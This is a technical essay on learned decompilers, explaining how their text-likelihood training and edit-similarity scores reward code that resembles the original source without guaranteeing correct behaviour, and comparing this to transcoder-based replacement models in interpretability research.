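# Learned decompilers that write fluent but wrong code, and the parallel with sparse replacement models

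## Decompilers, sparse replacement models and how each is trained

A decompiler translates machine code, the instructions a processor executes, into source code that a person can read. Security analysts use decompilers to study malware, which comes without source code, and engineers use them to migrate old software whose source is lost. For most of their history, decompilers have been collections of hand-written rules. In 2018 researchers began training neural networks to decompile code, and by 2024 those networks were large language models. Their output looks like code a programmer wrote, but sometimes it compiles, runs and does something the original program did not do.

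Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use a related method. They train a second, sparser network to imitate parts of the original, replace those parts with it, and treat its computation as a description of how they work. The replacement may produce the right outputs but compute them differently from the original.

### One function, compiled and decompiled

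A compiler translates source code into machine code, the reverse of what a decompiler does, and discards a good deal of information along the way. *LLM4Decompile* (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this loss with a C function named `func0`, which returns 1 if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold and 0 otherwise.

```c
int func0(float num[], int size, float threshold) {
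    int i, j;
    for (i = 0; i < size; i++)
        for (j = i + 1; j < size; j++)
            if (fabs(num[i] - num[j]) < threshold)
                return 1;
    return 0;
}
```

Assembly language is a readable notation in which each line stands for one machine instruction. An unoptimised `func0` with the same arguments contains these lines near its start (the text after each `#` is commentary):

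```
mov   %rdi,-0x18(%rbp)    # store the address of the list
mov   %esi,-0x1c(%rbp)    # store its length
movss %xmm0,-0x20(%rbp)   # store the threshold
movl  $0x0,-0x8(%rbp)     # set the first counter to 0
jmp   func0+0x88          # jump to the outer loop's test
mov   -0x8(%rbp),%eax     # load the first counter
add   $0x1,%eax           # add 1 to it
mov   %eax,-0x4(%rbp)     # save that as the second counter
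```

The variables survive only as distances from the address in the register `%rbp`, and the loops have turned into jumps. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, produces C-like pseudocode from the binary. Here is its version of `func0`, with `ABS` standing in for a long expression that takes an absolute value by masking bits:

```c
undefined4 func0(float param_1, long param_2, int param_3) {
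    int local_28, local_24;
    local_24 = 0;                        // i
    do {
        local_28 = local_24;             // j
        if (param_3 <= local_24) return 0;
        while (local_28 = local_28 + 1, local_28 < param_3) {
            // num[i] - num[j]
            if (ABS(*(float *)(param_2 + (long)local_24 * 4)
                  - *(float *)(param_2 + (long)local_28 * 4)) < param_1)
                return 1;
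        }
        local_24 = local_24 + 1;
    } while (true);
}
```

Ghidra's output preserves the logic of the source code but little else. Ghidra cannot recover the original names, so it numbers the variables. The list of floating-point numbers has become a `long`, an integer that the code uses as a memory address, and `num[i]` has become arithmetic on that address. The two `for` loops are now a `while` loop inside an endless `do` loop. The order of the arguments has also changed. The processor receives floating-point arguments in different registers from integers and addresses, so the binary doesn't record that the threshold came last. `undefined4` is a placeholder for four bytes of unknown type, and a C compiler will reject it unless it is defined.

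Decompilers do worse with structures, the composite types that C programmers define. *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) shows a short function, `cbor_encoder_init`, that fills in four named fields of a structure. The decompiled version replaces the structure with writes to memory 0, 8, 16 and 24 bytes past an address passed as an integer argument. It also returns a value, which the original does not.

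All this happens with optimisation switched off. The GCC compiler's optimisation levels run from O0 (none) to O3 (aggressive). Higher levels remove redundant instructions, keep more variables in registers and restructure loops. A compiler may also delete code that can never run, or replace a division with an equivalent multiplication. In *SLaDe*, Armengol-Estapé, Woodruff and colleagues (2023) compiled a small loop that adds a constant to each element of an array. At O3 it became 55 lines of assembly with several loops and vector instructions, which process multiple elements at once. Ghidra decompiled this correctly, but its output looked like the assembly.

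### Traditional and learned decompilers

Traditional decompilers such as Ghidra and its commercial counterpart Hex-Rays translate machine instructions into an intermediate language, work out which blocks of code can follow which, match the result against known patterns for loops and conditionals, and infer types from how the code uses each value. Where this analysis fails, they leave placeholders, and they can decline to decompile a construct. Dramko and colleagues compared 235 functions with the output of four such tools and sorted the defects into 52 kinds. Their taxonomy separates correctness issues, where the decompiled code means something different from the original, from readability issues, where it means the same thing but is hard to follow. Learned decompilers have greatly improved readability, but their effect on correctness is much less clear.

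A learned decompiler contains no hand-written rules about loops or types. Researchers take a large stock of source code, compile it, and train a neural network on the resulting pairs to predict the source from the compiled form. The usual objective is the one from machine translation. If $s$ is the compiled function as text, $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are the tokens (words and fragments of words) of the original source, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, training minimises

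$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(c_t \mid s, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}; \theta).$$

The loss is small when the network gives high probability to each next token in the programmer's source code. Tan and colleagues compiled every training function at all four optimisation levels, so the training data pairs each function's source with four assembly listings.

In an end-to-end system, the text $s$ is the assembly. In a refinement system, a traditional decompiler runs first, and $s$ is its output, which the network rewrites into cleaner C. Tan and colleagues built both kinds, LLM4Decompile-End and LLM4Decompile-Ref, and changed only the input to the framework. Refinement did better despite being trained on far less data, which makes sense if Ghidra, the traditional decompiler, has already recovered most of the logic.

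On `func0`, the end-to-end model produced two nested `for` loops over `float *x, int n, float eps`. The names are good guesses, and the code behaves like the original. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model without special training in decompilation, produced equally tidy code that indexes the data as `arr[outer][inner]`, as though the list were a list of lists. Given the original flat array, this version would treat the numbers as memory addresses. Neither output looks more reliable than the other. The fine-tuned model also printed `int` where Ghidra printed `undefined4`, which was correct but would have looked the same if it had been wrong.

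Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt (2022) pointed out in *Beyond the C* that a neural decompiler always produces some output, even for input quite unlike its training data, with no guarantee that the output is correct. They recommended using it alongside traditional tools, with the network producing a readable sketch and a person correcting the constants and operators against the assembly.

Katz, Ruchti and Schulte (2018), in *Using Recurrent Neural Networks for Decompilation*, used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time. *Towards Neural Decompilation* (2019) credits them with the first use of neural translation for decompilation. Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt moved to the transformer, now the dominant architecture in language modelling. They treated both the assembly and the source code as plain text, so the same method worked for C, Go, Fortran and OCaml. SLaDe, at about 200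 million parameters, added a separate program that infers missing type definitions, and handled both x86 and Arm processors. Nova (2023) reached one billion parameters. LLM4Decompile, first released in March 2024, ranged from 1.3 to 33 billion parameters and started from models already trained to write code. SK2Decompile (2025) recovers a function's structure first and its names afterwards.

*Idioms*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, addresses missing structure definitions. Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz observe that LLM4Decompile will write `struct FUN_0009ff84` without ever defining it, so readers can't tell which bytes of memory the code touches. Their models refine Hex-Rays output and predict a function and its type definitions together. Because a function tends to use only some of a structure's fields, the input also includes the function's callers and the functions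 it calls. On a hash-table lookup, Idioms produced a full structure definition with sensible field names, but it named a helper function `hash_get`, which was `gap_get` in the original source and `func1` in the Hex-Rays output. A name that appears in neither the decompiler's input nor the original source is an introduced symbol.

### Scoring the output

Researchers score learned decompilers on resemblance to the source, on whether the output compiles, and on whether it runs correctly. For resemblance the common score is edit similarity. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues define it as

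$$\text{edit similarity}(\hat c, c) = 1 - \frac{d(\hat c, c)}{|c|},$$

where $c$ is the original source, $\hat c$ the decompiler's output, $|c|$ the length of the original, and $d$ the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Identical texts score 1. An output more than twice as long as the original scores below zero. Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt report the fraction itself, an edit distance, for which lower is better.

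For `func0`, a wrong version can have a higher edit similarity than a correct one. The source above is 180 characters long when line breaks and indentation are collapsed to single spaces. Changing `j = i + 1` to `j = i` deletes four characters and gives an edit similarity of 0.98, but the function then begins by comparing the first number with itself, so it returns 1 for any non-empty list of finite numbers and any positive threshold. Renaming the parameters of the correct source to `x`, `n` and `eps` leaves its behaviour unchanged but lowers the score to about 0.8.

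Recompilability is the share of outputs that a compiler accepts. For $N$ functions, writing $[\,\cdot\,]$ for 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false,

$$\text{recompilability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [\hat c_i \text{ compiles}].$$

Re-executability asks in addition that the output pass the tests that come with the benchmark, here called the shipped tests. If $T_i$ is the set of test inputs for function $i$,

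$$\text{re-executability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [\hat c_i \text{ compiles and } \hat c_i(x) = c_i(x) \text{ for every } x \in T_i].$$

The two main sources of shipped tests are HumanEval-Decompile and ExeBench. HumanEval-Decompile contains 164 programming exercises that Tan and colleagues translated from Python into C, along with their tests. ExeBench is a set of real functions from GitHub with example inputs and outputs. Its test split has 5,000 functions.

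The set $T_i$ is small, and a function usually has too many possible inputs to test them all. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues acknowledge that no general procedure can decide whether two functions agree on every input, so they settle for agreement on a finite sample. A larger sample gives more confidence, but only a sample that covers every input gives certainty. An input on which the decompiled function and the original behave differently is a divergence. A function can have many divergences and still count as a success if none of them is in $T_i$. The damaged `func0` would pass any test suite in which every list contained a close pair.

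### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and replacement models

The networks that interpretability researchers study are mostly transformers too. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token of its input, and each layer adds to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which applies a nonlinear function to each token's vector separately. The numbers a network computes along the way are called its activations.

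Individual activations are hard to interpret. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and smear each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the smearing. It rebuilds a layer's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which may be active at a time, in the hope that each feature will match one concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard loss, which training averages over the activations from a large body of text:

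$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations, with $d$ entries, and $\hat h$ is its reconstruction. The vector $z$ holds the feature activations and is several times longer than $h$. The matrices $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ and the vectors $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. The second is the sparsity penalty, where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the feature activations and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

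Penalising the number of active features directly would be preferable, but almost every small change to the weights leaves that number unchanged, so gradient descent, which adjusts the weights, can't use it. Training penalises the size of the entries of $z$ instead. The autoencoder could lower this penalty without becoming any sparser by shrinking every entry of $z$ and enlarging $W_{\text{out}}$ to compensate. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ at length 1.

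An autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the network and leaves out how it got there. A transcoder is aimed at the step itself. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \lVert h^{\text{out}} - (W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}),$$

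with $h^{\text{in}}$ and $h^{\text{out}}$ for what goes into the MLP and what comes out. The only change from the autoencoder is that the vector to match is no longer the vector that goes in.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea across layers. In their cross-layer transcoder a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Write $z_{m,j}$ for the activation of feature $j$ at layer $m$, $v_j^{m\to k}$ for the vector it adds to the MLP output at layer $k$, and $L$ for the number of layers. Then

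$$\hat h_k^{\text{out}} = \sum_{m \le k} \sum_j z_{m,j}\, v_j^{m\to k},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLT}} = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \lVert h_k^{\text{out}} - \hat h_k^{\text{out}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{m=1}^{L} \sum_j \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert v_j^{m} \rVert\, z_{m,j}\right).$$

In the last term, $\lVert v_j^{m} \rVert$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all the feature's output vectors, and $c$ is a constant. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so the penalty barely increases when a strongly active feature becomes stronger, which brings it closer to a count of active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders with between 300,000 and 30 million features, the largest for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

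A replacement model is the original network with transcoder reconstructions in place of its MLP layers. Attention runs as before. Each layer works on inputs that earlier reconstructions have distorted, so errors can build up. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

To study one particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the scaling factors from its normalisation steps, then hold both fixed. At every layer and token position they also compute the error term

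$$\varepsilon_k = h_k^{\text{out}} - \hat h_k^{\text{out}}$$

and add it back to the reconstruction. The local model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, on that prompt. It would do so with a badly trained transcoder as well, since the error terms make up whatever is missing, so the exact match is no evidence that the transcoder learned anything. What the construction provides is a way to trace influence from feature to feature. For a prompt that leads the model to complete the initials of "The National Digital Analytics Group", the resulting graph has paths from the features for Digital, Analytics and Group, through features that promote each word's first letter, to the output "DAG".

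The original network may reach "DAG" in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement between the two models' mechanisms mechanistic faithfulness, and measure it by disturbing both models in the same way and comparing how they respond. They liken the local model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from it.

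A decompiler is trained to reproduce the text of a program, but its users want code that behaves like the original. A transcoder is trained to reproduce behaviour, in the form of an MLP layer's output vector, while its users want to understand the mechanism behind that output. In both cases, the loss does not measure the property users rely on. How often does a system trained to resemble its target also preserve what the target computes?

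## What training on source text does and does not reward

The argument that a learned decompiler's output can resemble the original source but behave differently starts from the training loss. The next-token loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}}$ sums the negative log of the probability that the model gave each token of the original source. Every token has the same weight, whether it is a variable name, a closing brace or a comparison operator. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) object that this loss rewards resemblance to the original text and never checks whether the decompiled program does the same thing as the original. They see the same gap in SK2Decompile's reinforcement learning, whose rewards concern compiling and names.

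Consider a function that adds up the `n` numbers in a list, written without optional spaces so that it is 65 characters long:

```c
int sum(int*a,int n){int i,s=0;for(i=0;i<n;i++)s+=a[i];return s;}
```

If each C symbol is one token, the function has 42 tokens. Thirteen are names and one is the `<` that stops the loop. Suppose a half-trained model gives `<` a probability of 0.9, with the rest on `<=`, and gives the name `s` a probability of 0.2 where it first appears. Raising the probability of `<` to 0.99 lowers the loss by $\log(0.99/0.9) = \log 1.1 \approx 0.095$, and raising the probability of `s` to 0.22 lowers it by the same amount. The change to `<` cuts the rate of a serious bug from one output in ten to one in a hundred, while the change to `s` makes the model slightly more likely to call the running total `s`.

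The loss does register mistakes on operators, but it weights them the same as mistakes on other tokens. If the model had given either `<` or `s` a probability of only 0.01, that token would have added 4.6 to the loss.

### A one-character bug and a harmless rewrite

Here are two other versions of the function:

```c
int sum(int*a,int n){int i,s=0;for(i=0;i<=n;i++)s+=a[i];return s;}
int sum(int*v,int k){int j=0,t=0;while(j<k)t+=v[j++];return t;}
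```

The version with `<=` differs from the original by one inserted character, so its edit similarity is $1 - 1/65 \approx 0.985$. But it adds `a[n]` to the total, which lies just past the end of the list, so the result is wrong unless that memory happens to hold zero. The version with the `while` loop returns the same result as the original on every valid input, but turning it into the original takes 25 single-character edits, so its edit similarity is $1 - 25/65 \approx 0.62$. As with `func0`, the broken version has the higher edit similarity.

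The loss has much the same weakness as edit similarity, although it is computed from probabilities rather than finished outputs. The loss at a token is 0.69 whether the model splits its probability evenly between `for` and `while` or between `<` and `<=`. Both `for` and `while` can lead to a correct program, but in the second case half of the model's outputs read past the end of the list.

Researchers in program synthesis, where a model writes a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, described this problem before language models became common in decompilation. *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (Bunel, Hausknecht et al., 2018) calls it program aliasing. It gives an example in Karel, a small teaching language, where two programs solve the same task. One repeats a block of commands four times, and the other repeats the block until it finds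 a marker on the ground. If the training data contains the first program, likelihood training penalises the second, even though it also solves the task.

Bunel and colleagues replaced the likelihood objective with reinforcement learning that rewards any program consistent with the input-output examples. This improved accuracy, especially when training data was scarce. The parallel with decompilation is imperfect because a handful of examples leaves open what the program should do on other inputs, whereas a binary determines what the function does on all of them. In decompilation, the programs that likelihood training wrongly penalises are therefore fully correct.

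### Why the errors are fluent

Mistakes in decompiled code are rarely obvious, because the model has to replace the names and type definitions that the compiler discarded, and it uses whatever programmers usually write around similar code.

Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, measured which parts of a program are hardest to predict. They ran two LLM4Decompile models, one that reads assembly and one that reads Ghidra output, on 100 functions from each of two benchmarks. At every position they gave the model the correct source code up to that point and checked whether its top prediction was the true next token. Averaged over the four combinations of model and benchmark, the models correctly predicted 76.3% of names and 73.8% of keywords, compared with 87.4% of operators, 87.8% of literal values and 88.5% of brackets and punctuation. They attribute the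 low keyword score to qualifiers such as `const` and `static`, which compilation discards along with the names.

The figure for names probably overstates how well the models recover them, because a model can copy a name that has already appeared, and only five of the thirteen names in the array-sum function are first appearances. The figure for operators is harder to interpret. Mächtle and colleagues describe operators and punctuation as recovered almost perfectly, yet the models' top prediction missed about one operator in eight. Some of those misses are harmless, since `i++` and `i+=1` do the same thing, as do `i<n` and `n>i`. Others are bugs, such as `<=` in place of `<`. Comparing tokens with the original source cannot distinguish the harmless misses from the bugs.

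With structures, a guess about names can change what the code does. Hex-Rays prints `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)` for the four bytes that start 40 bytes past the address `a1`. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model that turns this into ordinary C has to supply a field, a type or a function that the binary does not contain. It might write `conn->timeout`, which is much easier to read. But if its definition of the structure puts `timeout` at byte 36, or makes it eight bytes wide, the code will compile and access the wrong memory.

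Liu and colleagues looked for introduced symbols in about 40,000 pairs of functions and their decompiled versions. When Ghidra's output failed to compile, the compiler error named a Ghidra placeholder or similar leftover in 43% of cases. When output from the models trained to decompile failed to compile, the error named an introduced symbol in 42% to 72% of cases. Introduced fields appeared in at most 2% of outputs on the standard benchmarks, because most of those functions take plain numbers and arrays. On functions with known vulnerabilities from real projects, which use their own structures, the rate reached 56% to 72% for three of the systems. Liu and colleagues inspected 60 flagged outputs by hand and found that only 12% of the introduced symbols stood for something that did not exist. In the rest, the decompiler had renamed or replaced something real, most often by calling a standard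 library function where the project had used its own macro or wrapper.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) helps explain this pattern by distinguishing arbitrary facts from systematic ones. An arbitrary fact, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, follows from no rule, so a model that has not seen it can only guess. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true, must invent such facts at a rate close to the share that appear exactly once in its training data. They find no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, and no clear one for errors that a reader could catch by comparing the output with a source document given to the model.

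Kalai and Vempala do not discuss decompilers, but the distinction carries over fairly well. Names are arbitrary, and nothing in the binary from the Idioms example could have shown that the programmer called the function `gap_get` rather than `hash_get`. Behaviour is closer to the systematic kind, because the binary determines it. In some cases one can check it by recompiling the output and seeing whether this produces the same machine code.

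A traditional decompiler marks what it cannot recover with `undefined4` or a raw offset. Likelihood training discourages this because the training targets are finished source files, in which no programmer has written `undefined4`, so the loss is lowest when the probability of that token is close to zero. Kalai and Vempala make a similar remark about ordinary text, where a sentence that breaks off with an admission of ignorance is unlikely because the training data has few such sentences. Scoring adds to the pressure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. Recompilability also rewards guessing, because a function with an undefined placeholder fails to compile,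 while one with an invented type may well succeed.

### What a perfect likelihood model would write

The argument so far suggests that the loss is simply the wrong one, but this goes too far. Suppose the compiler is deterministic, so that it always turns a given source $c$ into the same machine code $K(c)$. If $p(c)$ is how often programmers write $c$, then the true distribution of sources for a given piece of machine code $s$ is

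$$p(c \mid s) = \frac{p(c)\,[K(c) = s]}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\,[K(c') = s]},$$

where the bracket is 1 if $c$ compiles to $s$ and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all the code that programmers write, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}}] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,H(p(\cdot \mid s)) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big].$$

The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about the source that remains once the machine code is known, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and it is zero only when the two are equal. A model that reaches the minimum therefore gives no probability to any source that does not compile to $s$.

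The `<=` version of the array-sum function needs a different jump condition from the original, so it compiles to different machine code and a perfect likelihood model would never write it. The `while` version would keep some probability if the compiler produced the same instructions for it as for the original. The model would still get names wrong, because many differently named programs compile to the same $s$, but every program it wrote would do what the binary does. Training on binaries from four optimisation levels doesn't change this much, since each source with any probability would still compile to $s$ at one of the levels.

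A common explanation for wrong decompilations is that compilation loses information. *CoDe-R* (Zhang and Li, 2026) calls the direct mapping from assembly to source ill-posed, because compilers often turn distinct sources into identical assembly, and traces logical errors in the output to this loss. However, two sources that compile to identical assembly also behave identically once compiled. The lost information can explain why a model writes `hash_get` for `gap_get`, but not, by itself, why it writes `<=` for `<`.

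More generally, Kalai and colleagues write that a base model that exactly matched an error-free training distribution would make no errors, but would need a prohibitive amount of data. They also prove a lower bound on the error rate of real models. Roughly, when a model is well calibrated and invalid texts vastly outnumber valid ones, its rate of invalid output is at least twice the rate at which its own probabilities misclassify texts as valid or invalid. Applying this to decompilers is an inference from their work and the formula above, and it depends on some conditions.

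Most importantly, $s$ must contain everything that determines the function's behaviour, and the text a decompiler receives often does not. Ghidra's version of `func0` refers to one constant only by its address, `_DAT_00402010`. If a function multiplies by a number stored in this way, its listing can look the same whatever the number is, and even a perfect likelihood model would have to guess. Calls to other functions raise the same problem when the listing omits their targets. The formula also does not constrain the model on kinds of machine code absent from training, such as deliberately obfuscated binaries. Programs whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined are another exception, because recompiling them with different settings can change what they do.

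The loss is also rather flat near its minimum. A model could match the true distribution except that, for every function, it puts 10% of its probability on programs that do the wrong thing. Its average loss per function would be only $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$ above the minimum, whether those programs contain small slips or complete nonsense. A single name with a probability of 0.2 adds 1.6. Training would have to remove that 0.105 while most of the remaining loss came from names that nobody could predict. The true distribution does minimize the loss, but a model can be very close to the minimum and still write a wrong program one time in ten.

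### Where trained models fall short

Likelihood training does improve the correctness of decompiled code. Before training on decompilation, the 6.7-billion-parameter model that Tan and colleagues started from produced no functions that passed their tests. After training on the next-token loss, it passed on 45.4% of HumanEval-Decompile and 18.0% of ExeBench. The loss does not measure test results, so the gain must have come from learning to predict source code. This is expected from the formula, because a model can't reliably predict whether the next token is `<` or `<=` without using the jump instruction, so better prediction also makes the code behave more correctly.

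Tan and colleagues also trained the same model with the same loss on two different datasets. One dataset had 7.2 million functions that compile but cannot run because the addresses of the functions they call are missing. The model trained on it passed on 37.5% of HumanEval-Decompile, whose functions need only the standard library, but on only 6.8% of ExeBench, where functions often call others from the same project. The other dataset had 1.6 million functions that do run. The model trained on it passed on 26.7% of ExeBench and 23.8% of HumanEval-Decompile. Because the objective was the same in both runs, the differences must come from the amount of data and how well it matched the test functions, including whether the calls were intact.

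Even when the input contains the relevant information, a trained model may not use it. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a function that splits a number into two factors that are as close together as possible. LLM4Decompile's version has sensible structure and short, natural variable names, but it leaves out the check that the two factors multiply to the input number. For 12, both versions return 4 and 3. For 10, the original function returns 5 and 2, while the decompiled version returns 3 and 3. Ghidra's output for the same binary includes the check, as `iVar1 * iVar2 == param_2`, so the compiler had not deleted it.

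Decaf's model wrote a correct version of this function and, among its lower-ranked candidates, one that is incorrect because it is missing a check. Both are fluent, and both invent a structure for the dimensions of an image, whereas the original stored its results in a plain array. The invented structure was harmless in this case.

Refinement systems can have a related problem. *ASAP* (2026) gives a model both a traditional decompiler's pseudocode and the assembly, which could lead the model to rely on the pseudocode and neglect the assembly. To prevent this, *ASAP* hides parts of the pseudocode during training and adds a loss term that pushes the next-token loss with the real assembly below the loss with zeros in its place. By itself, the next-token loss rewards any method of predicting the right tokens, including one that works for most functions but fails on those where the pseudocode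 is wrong.

Drawing many outputs for the same function is another way to estimate how far a trained model's distribution is from the ideal one. A perfect likelihood model with complete inputs would produce only correct samples. Mächtle and colleagues drew 100 samples per function and found at least one that passed the tests for between 75.7% and 92.7% of functions, depending on the benchmark and input. They take this as evidence that the model can usually generate a correct program. But these percentages exclude functions for which no sample compiled. For ExeBench functions read from assembly, this removed 572 of 1,000, so the model found a passing program for only about 32% of the full set. On HumanEval-Decompile with Ghidra input, where the exclusion removed few functions, the figure stays at about 90%.

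The same samples show how well the model's probabilities separate correct programs from incorrect ones. On HumanEval-Decompile with Ghidra input, a compilable sample picked at random passed 68.2% of the time, while the one with the highest average probability per token passed 73.3% of the time. On ExeBench with Ghidra input, the gain was less than one percentage point, which is within the noise. The model's probabilities carry some information about correctness, but the model still assigns a good deal of probability to wrong programs.

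Shypula and colleagues report that their model, also trained on likelihood, produced a correct program 60% of the time with one sample and 88% of the time with 32. If each sample had a 60% chance of being correct, whatever the function, 32 samples would almost never all be wrong. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain functions, and for about one in eight functions all 32 samples were wrong.

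## Benchmark scores: text similarity, readability, compiling and passing tests

Training a decompiler to predict source text makes its output more similar to the original and more often correct, but similarity and correctness need not improve at the same rate. Several benchmarks score the same outputs in more than one way, so readers can check whether the scores rise and fall together. On the best-known benchmark, the output of learned decompilers has low edit similarity to the source, contrary to the common impression that they reproduce it almost word for word and get only details wrong.

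### Edit similarity and the shipped tests

Tan and colleagues scored their 2024 models on HumanEval-Decompile at all four optimisation levels. The table gives the averages, with edit similarity as a percentage.

| System | Edit similarity (%) | Re-executability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra alone | 6.2 | 20.1 |
| Ghidra's output rewritten by GPT-4o | 5.7 | 35.2 |
| LLM4Decompile-End, 6.7 billion parameters | 13.5 | 45.4 |
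| LLM4Decompile-Ref, 1.3 billion | 13.5 | 46.0 |
| LLM4Decompile-Ref, 33 billion | 14.0 | 50.9 |
| LLM4Decompile-Ref, 6.7 billion | 13.8 | 52.7 |
| LLM4Decompile-Ref, 22 billion | 13.9 | 64.2 |

Among the five fine-tuned models, edit similarity varies by half a point and re-executability by 19 points. When GPT-4o rewrote Ghidra's output, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Tan and colleagues observe that GPT-4o repaired types such as `undefined4` but struggled to turn Ghidra's loops and address arithmetic back into ordinary C. Fixing a type changes only a few characters, but it can be enough to make the function compile.

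The fine-tuned models score about 14% on similarity, against about 6% for Ghidra. The absolute figures are harder to interpret. By the definition given earlier, the fine-tuned model's version of `func0` would score nearly 80%, so an average of 13.5% is surprisingly low. Tan and colleagues also note that a score of 15 may seem low for code closely aligned with the source. *Decompile-Bench* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, later used a new translation of the same exercises and reported 18.5% for Ghidra, up from 6.2%. Differences in formatting, or in how the scoring script prepares the text, could explain the increase. The ratio is more stable, since the end-to-end model scored about twice as high as Ghidra in both papers.

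Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade readability from 1 to 5 by comparing each output with the source code, and they describe a 4 as nearly identical to the original. LLM4Decompile-End averaged 3.5, Ghidra 2.6 and GPT-4o's own decompilations 2.4. On unoptimised code, LLM4Decompile-End averaged 4.07, but 32% of its outputs failed their tests.

The measures all fall when the task gets harder. From O0 to O3, LLM4Decompile-End's re-executability drops from 68.1% to 37.2%, its edit similarity from 15.6% to 12.7% and its grade from 4.1 to 3.2. So a similarity score can show that optimised code is harder to decompile, but it is a poor guide to which of two fine-tuned models decompiles better.

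HumanEval-Decompile is also a small and easy test. Each system produces 656 outputs, four for each exercise, so one percentage point is about seven outputs. The exercises are short, and their Python originals have been public since 2021, so a model pretrained on public code may have seen the solutions. The exercises also lack the obfuscation that an analyst would find in malware. Tan and colleagues tried control flow flattening, which breaks a function into blocks and runs them from a `switch` statement inside a loop. The 6.7-billion-parameter refinement model fell from 52.7% to 5.2%, below Ghidra's 7.9%. With bogus control flow, which inserts extra blocks and misleading jumps, the model beat Ghidra, but only by 11.6% to 4.4%.

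### Similarity and correctness function by function

Averages can hide a relationship that holds for individual functions. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues looked for one on ExeBench by correlating each output's edit similarity with whether it passed its tests. The correlation for their own model, SLaDe, was 0.53 on unoptimised x86 code, 0.58 on Arm code at O0 and 0.60 on Arm code at O3. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.32 for ChatGPT and from 0.01 to 0.16 for Ghidra.

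A correlation of 0.6 means that similarity accounts for about a third of the variation in passing. That makes it a useful predictor, but only for a model whose correct outputs look like the source. SLaDe often writes something close to the original function, and a near-copy is usually correct. Ghidra's correct outputs look like its incorrect ones, so similarity to the source barely helps tell them apart.

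Armengol-Estapé and colleagues describe two failures in which SLaDe's output was close to correct. In one, it gave a matrix argument the type `float` because most matrices in its training data hold floats. In the other, its code for a function that updates a structure was broadly right but used `++` where the source had `+= incr`, and `--` where the source had `++`. Ghidra decompiled the unoptimised version of that function correctly, but its output for the O3 version did not compile.

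On unoptimised x86 code, SLaDe passed the tests for 59.5% of ExeBench functions with an edit similarity of 71%, against 22.2% and 44% for ChatGPT. At O3, SLaDe passed on 52.2% and ChatGPT on 13.6%. These numbers favour SLaDe because the researchers generated five candidates per function and kept the first that passed the tests. An analyst with an unknown binary has no tests for choosing between candidates. On a simpler set of 112 programs with plain argument types, Ghidra was slightly more accurate than SLaDe on unoptimised x86 code and clearly more accurate on unoptimised Arm code, although SLaDe's similarity was more than double Ghidra's.

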